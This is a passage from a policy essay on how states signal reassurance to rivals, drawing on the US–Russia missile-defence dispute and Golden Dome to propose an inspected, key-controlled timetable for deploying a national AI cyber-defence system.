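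On 15 March 2013 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel cancelled the fourth phase. His prepared statement said only that the United States was restructuring the programme, and the cancellation became clear when reporters asked questions, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *U.S. Announces EPAA Phase IV cancellation* (2013). He also announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska, in addition to the 30 already there and on the west coast. AFP's *Russia sees 'no concession' in US missile defence move* (2013) quotes Ryabkov's response: "This is not a concession to Russia." The two governments agreed to resume talks, but Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov still wanted "clear-cut guarantees", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Talks Resume*. In 2016 President Putin was still describing the sites in Romania and Poland as part of America's strategic nuclear capability, according to PONARS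 Eurasia.

### Why Moscow was not satisfied

One explanation is that the American measures were inadequate. The joint centres, exercises and test visits required the United States to give up little, so it could have offered them even if it secretly wanted to be able to stop Russian missiles. Cancelling the fourth phase did remove a planned capability, but Russian officials privately told Giles and Monaghan that they discounted the cancellation because the stated reasons had nothing to do with Russia and the programme might return. The Alaskan interceptors made things worse. *The New US Plans for Missile Defense* (Sokov and Pomper, 2013) notes that the Russian defence ministry had included interceptors in Alaska when it simulated the threat the year before, and that Washington announced the changes without consulting Moscow.

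Russia may also have feared later upgrades. In *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, Sankaran calculated which Russian long-range missiles the fastest interceptor could have reached from Poland. If launched at the same moment as a missile, it could have reached those from five sites in western Russia, but not from at least nine others. With a delay of more than 45 seconds it could have reached none, and a realistic delay was at least 155 seconds.

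But the United States was also planning satellites that could track missiles earlier. If they had cut the delay below 155 seconds, ships in the North and Barents Seas carrying the fastest interceptor could have hit Russian missiles. Washington cancelled the satellites as well, but a later president could have revived both programmes. Ryabkov said that ships could move into position within days, and Lavrov complained that without limits there might be a fifth, sixth or seventh phase. This fear would explain why Russia still wanted a guarantee after Washington cancelled the fourth phase.

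A third explanation is that Russian leaders preferred to keep the grievance. Podvig (2012), in *Point of distraction*, argued that the dispute let them portray Russia as a country under siege, which deflected challenges to their legitimacy. Russia presented several new missiles as responses to the American system, but Podvig thought it would have built them anyway. Yury Solomonov, a leading Russian missile designer, said that in most cases the threat "has simply been invented". Even Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, a frequent critic of the American plans, said in April 2013 that the shield posed no military threat because Russia had worked out how to penetrate it.

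These remarks are good evidence that some informed Russians did not fear the system as planned. They are weaker evidence about whether those Russians feared later upgrades, which nobody had yet designed. Both motives probably mattered, with real uncertainty about the future making a useful grievance easier to sustain.

The United States could have learned more about Russia's motives by offering a real limit. Russia should have been interested in, say, a five-year cap on interceptor speed if it mainly feared upgrades, but would probably have found a reason to refuse if it mainly wanted to keep its grievance. Sokov and Pomper thought Moscow might consider a temporary compromise. The Senate would have been a serious obstacle, so American politics helped prevent the most informative test of those motives.

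Reassuring a rival can also alarm allies. The 2009 cancellation fell on the seventieth anniversary of the Soviet invasion of Poland, and many Poles felt betrayed. A sender should therefore explain its concessions to its allies before the rival tells them.

### Russia, China and Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on what became Golden Dome, a missile defence that would include interceptors in space. NATO had insisted that its own missile defence was not directed at Russia, but Golden Dome is openly meant to stop missiles from "peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China.

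In May 2025 China and Russia accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, notes that their earlier complaints about missile defence were much shorter. They condemned Golden Dome again in May 2026, citing its aim of stopping missiles from peer adversaries, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

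It is harder to tell how far Golden Dome has changed what they build. Lamb and Grego expect more warheads, missiles that evade the defence, and anti-satellite weapons. Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles, because New START expired in February 2026. Mulko (2026) reports in *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса* that in August the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko presented tests of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile as a response to Golden Dome. But Putin had already unveiled that missile in 2018. Golden Dome may be giving such programmes more support, but Russia would probably have continued some of them without it.

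### A timetable for an AI defence

Suppose that in January 2027 a state decides to build an AI system that will repair its software, block intrusions and detect rogue agents, and that it wants to switch the system on in December. It could use the following timetable.

| Date | Measure | What it shows | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2027** | Ask the rival privately what it fears; open an incident channel | Little about intentions, but it guides the later steps | Nobody answers test calls by March |
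| **February** | Start sending software repairs to everyone at once, and stop keeping flaws secret | The sender will give up something useful for attack | The rival finds many flaws that the sender has not reported |
| **1 March** | Announce the system, its limits and this timetable together | What the sender has promised | The announcement leaves out an important power |
| **March to October** | Build the gateways, then let inspectors check the cables | The declared system cannot reach foreign networks directly | Inspectors find a hidden cable or cannot enter part of the site |
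| **20 October** | Give 42 days' notice of activation | When to expect unusual activity | The system starts early |
| **November** | Test the finished model in front of inspectors | What the declared model can do, and whether it refuses to attack | The model fails, or a different one enters service |
| **1 December** | Switch the system on for home networks only | Whether the sender keeps to the limits in practice | The system enters a foreign network |
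| **June 2028** | Allow shutdowns abroad with four of seven states' keys | The sender and its two allies cannot authorise them alone | The system acts abroad with fewer keys |

Before announcing the system, the sender changes how it handles software flaws, so the rival learns of the system along with evidence of restraint. The sender also gives up the flaws it has kept secret early, while its lead is still limited, which by Kydd's reasoning makes the sacrifice more informative.

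If a step fails, the capability that depends on it should wait. For example, the system should not go live if inspectors have found a hidden cable. But the rival should not be able to block the sender's defence by refusing to take part. If it won't send inspectors, the sender could invite neutral ones and still protect its home networks from December, while keeping the system's ability to act abroad switched off.

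The sender should also ask for something in return. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes in order to stop their progress. The rival could make that promise in March, when the sender publishes its limits, and agree to receive inspectors' reports instead of trying to penetrate the site.

### What a second signal adds

In the earlier example, the rival lowered its estimate of the chance that the sender was hostile from 40% to about 27% after a signal that 90% of peaceful senders and 50% of hostile ones would give. Suppose the sender adds a second signal with the same percentages, and being able to fake one doesn't make the other easier to fake. Out of 60 peaceful senders and 40 hostile ones, about 49 of the peaceful senders and 10 of the hostile ones would give both signals, so the rival's estimate falls to about 17%.

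If the second signal repeats the first, every sender that gives one will also give the other, and the estimate stays at about 27%. In an intermediate case, where 80% of the hostile senders that faked the first signal could also fake the second and nothing changed for peaceful senders, the estimate would fall only to about 25%.

The rival would act if the total risk rose above 30%. With one signal, the risk passes that threshold if the chance that a peaceful sender would later turn hostile is more than about 4%. Adding the independent signal raises this limit to about 16%.

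The sender can judge whether two signals are independent by asking what a hostile state would have to do to fake each one. A state that planned to replace its model after the November test could fake both the test scores and a published promise that the model would respect sovereignty. Hiding a cable would require a separate deception, so the cable inspection adds new evidence. NATO's offers to Russia mostly repeated the same evidence, because the centres, exercises and test visits all concerned the existing system, and a government planning dangerous upgrades could have offered all of them.

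Promising a signal and then not sending it can do more harm than never promising it. If the rival expects both signals and sees only the first, about 5 of the 60 peaceful senders and 10 of the 40 hostile ones fit what it has seen. Its estimate of the chance that the sender is hostile rises to about 65%, above the original 40%. A sender should therefore only put a measure in its timetable if it is fairly sure that its legislature, companies and armed forces will let it deliver.

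### Signs that reassurance is working or failing

Patell and Guest warn that a sender may learn too late that its rival never believed it. The sender should therefore write down what it expects to see, and by what date, before it takes the first step.

| Sign | Working | Failing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | The rival slows work on ways to disable the system | It starts a crash programme or pays for more sabotage units | It may have planned the spending years earlier |
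| **Alert levels** | Its forces stay at normal readiness during announced tests | They go on alert despite the notice | They may not have noticed the test |
| **Doctrine** | It renounces attacks on AI sites | It gives commanders authority to strike early | Published doctrine can be propaganda |
| **Private statements** | Its officials tell each other that the limits are real | They are more worried in private than in public | One faction may not speak for the government |
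| **Willingness to reciprocate** | It accepts inspections and limits its own systems | It collects information and gives none | A weaker rival may have more to hide |

These signs appear at different speeds. Alert levels can change within hours of a test, while a spending change may take a year to show up in a budget. In the first months, the sender would have to rely mostly on alert levels and private statements.

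It also needs a baseline from before the announcement. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage was approaching. If similar experts were privately much more worried six months after a sender announced its system, the measures would probably be failing, even if public statements stayed friendly. The sender would still have to consider whether something else had alarmed them, such as a new model from one of its companies.

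Reciprocity can be hard to interpret. The United States briefed Russia in detail on its missile defence plans and got little in return. Giles and Monaghan suggest that Russia may have lacked the capability it implied it could contribute. A sender could first ask for something easier to give, such as a named official who will answer the incident line at night.

### How a sender can deceive itself

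Officials who know that their intentions are good may find it hard to see why anyone would doubt them. After NATO and Russian representatives met in Sochi in July 2011, one Russian headline described a deadlock over missile defence, while NATO's headline announced progress. When the United States cancelled the fourth phase in March 2013, many people there and in allied countries expected Russia to appreciate the concession, but Moscow was thinking about what the United States could still build.

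The careers and budgets of the people running the system also depend on its success, so they should not be the only ones to judge whether it frightens the rival. A separate team with access to intelligence on the rival's private reactions could argue the rival's case. The team should report to someone who does not run the programme and should compare events with the predictions officials wrote down at the start.

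The team could also ask how the sender would react if the rival built the same system under the same limits. If the sender's own analysts would demand to inspect a particular military base, the rival will probably want the same access. Americans have been in the rival's position. Giles and Monaghan recall that reports of a planned Soviet missile defence led President Johnson to approve an American one in 1967.

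The opposite mistake is to treat every complaint as proof that reassurance has failed. A rival can complain to win concessions, or because hostility is politically useful at home. If its forces stay calm and it stops funding countermeasures, the sender may have reassured it enough, even if it keeps complaining.

### When AI progress outdates a measure

The timetable reaches activation after eleven months. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete would grow about fivefold in that time. It would almost triple between the November test and the following June, when the system could first act abroad. Testing the November model would therefore provide little evidence about its successor in June.

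The sender could therefore give each approval an expiry date. If inspectors had not tested the current model in the past 90 days, the system would lose its power to act abroad and switch to an approved older model at home. Models can change a lot in 90 days at this pace, so a large jump in capability should trigger a new test immediately.

Progress in AI can also make a sacrifice less convincing. A hostile sender loses a lot by giving up a stock of secret flaws while flaws are hard to find, but almost nothing once its AI can find new ones in a day. Suppose the share of hostile senders willing to give up their stock rises from 50% to 70%. A rival relying on that signal alone should raise its estimate from about 27% to about 34%, above the level at which it would act, even though the sender has kept its promise. The sender would then need to replace the signal with one that is still hard to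 fake, such as placing a large share of its training compute abroad.

If the model is ready sooner than planned, say in June when the gateways won't be ready until August, the sender will be tempted to switch it on without them, especially if attacks are getting worse. The sender could prepare by building a smaller version that runs on computers with no outside connection and writes repairs for staff to check and install. That version would not need the gateways, so it could start protecting the country months before the full system.
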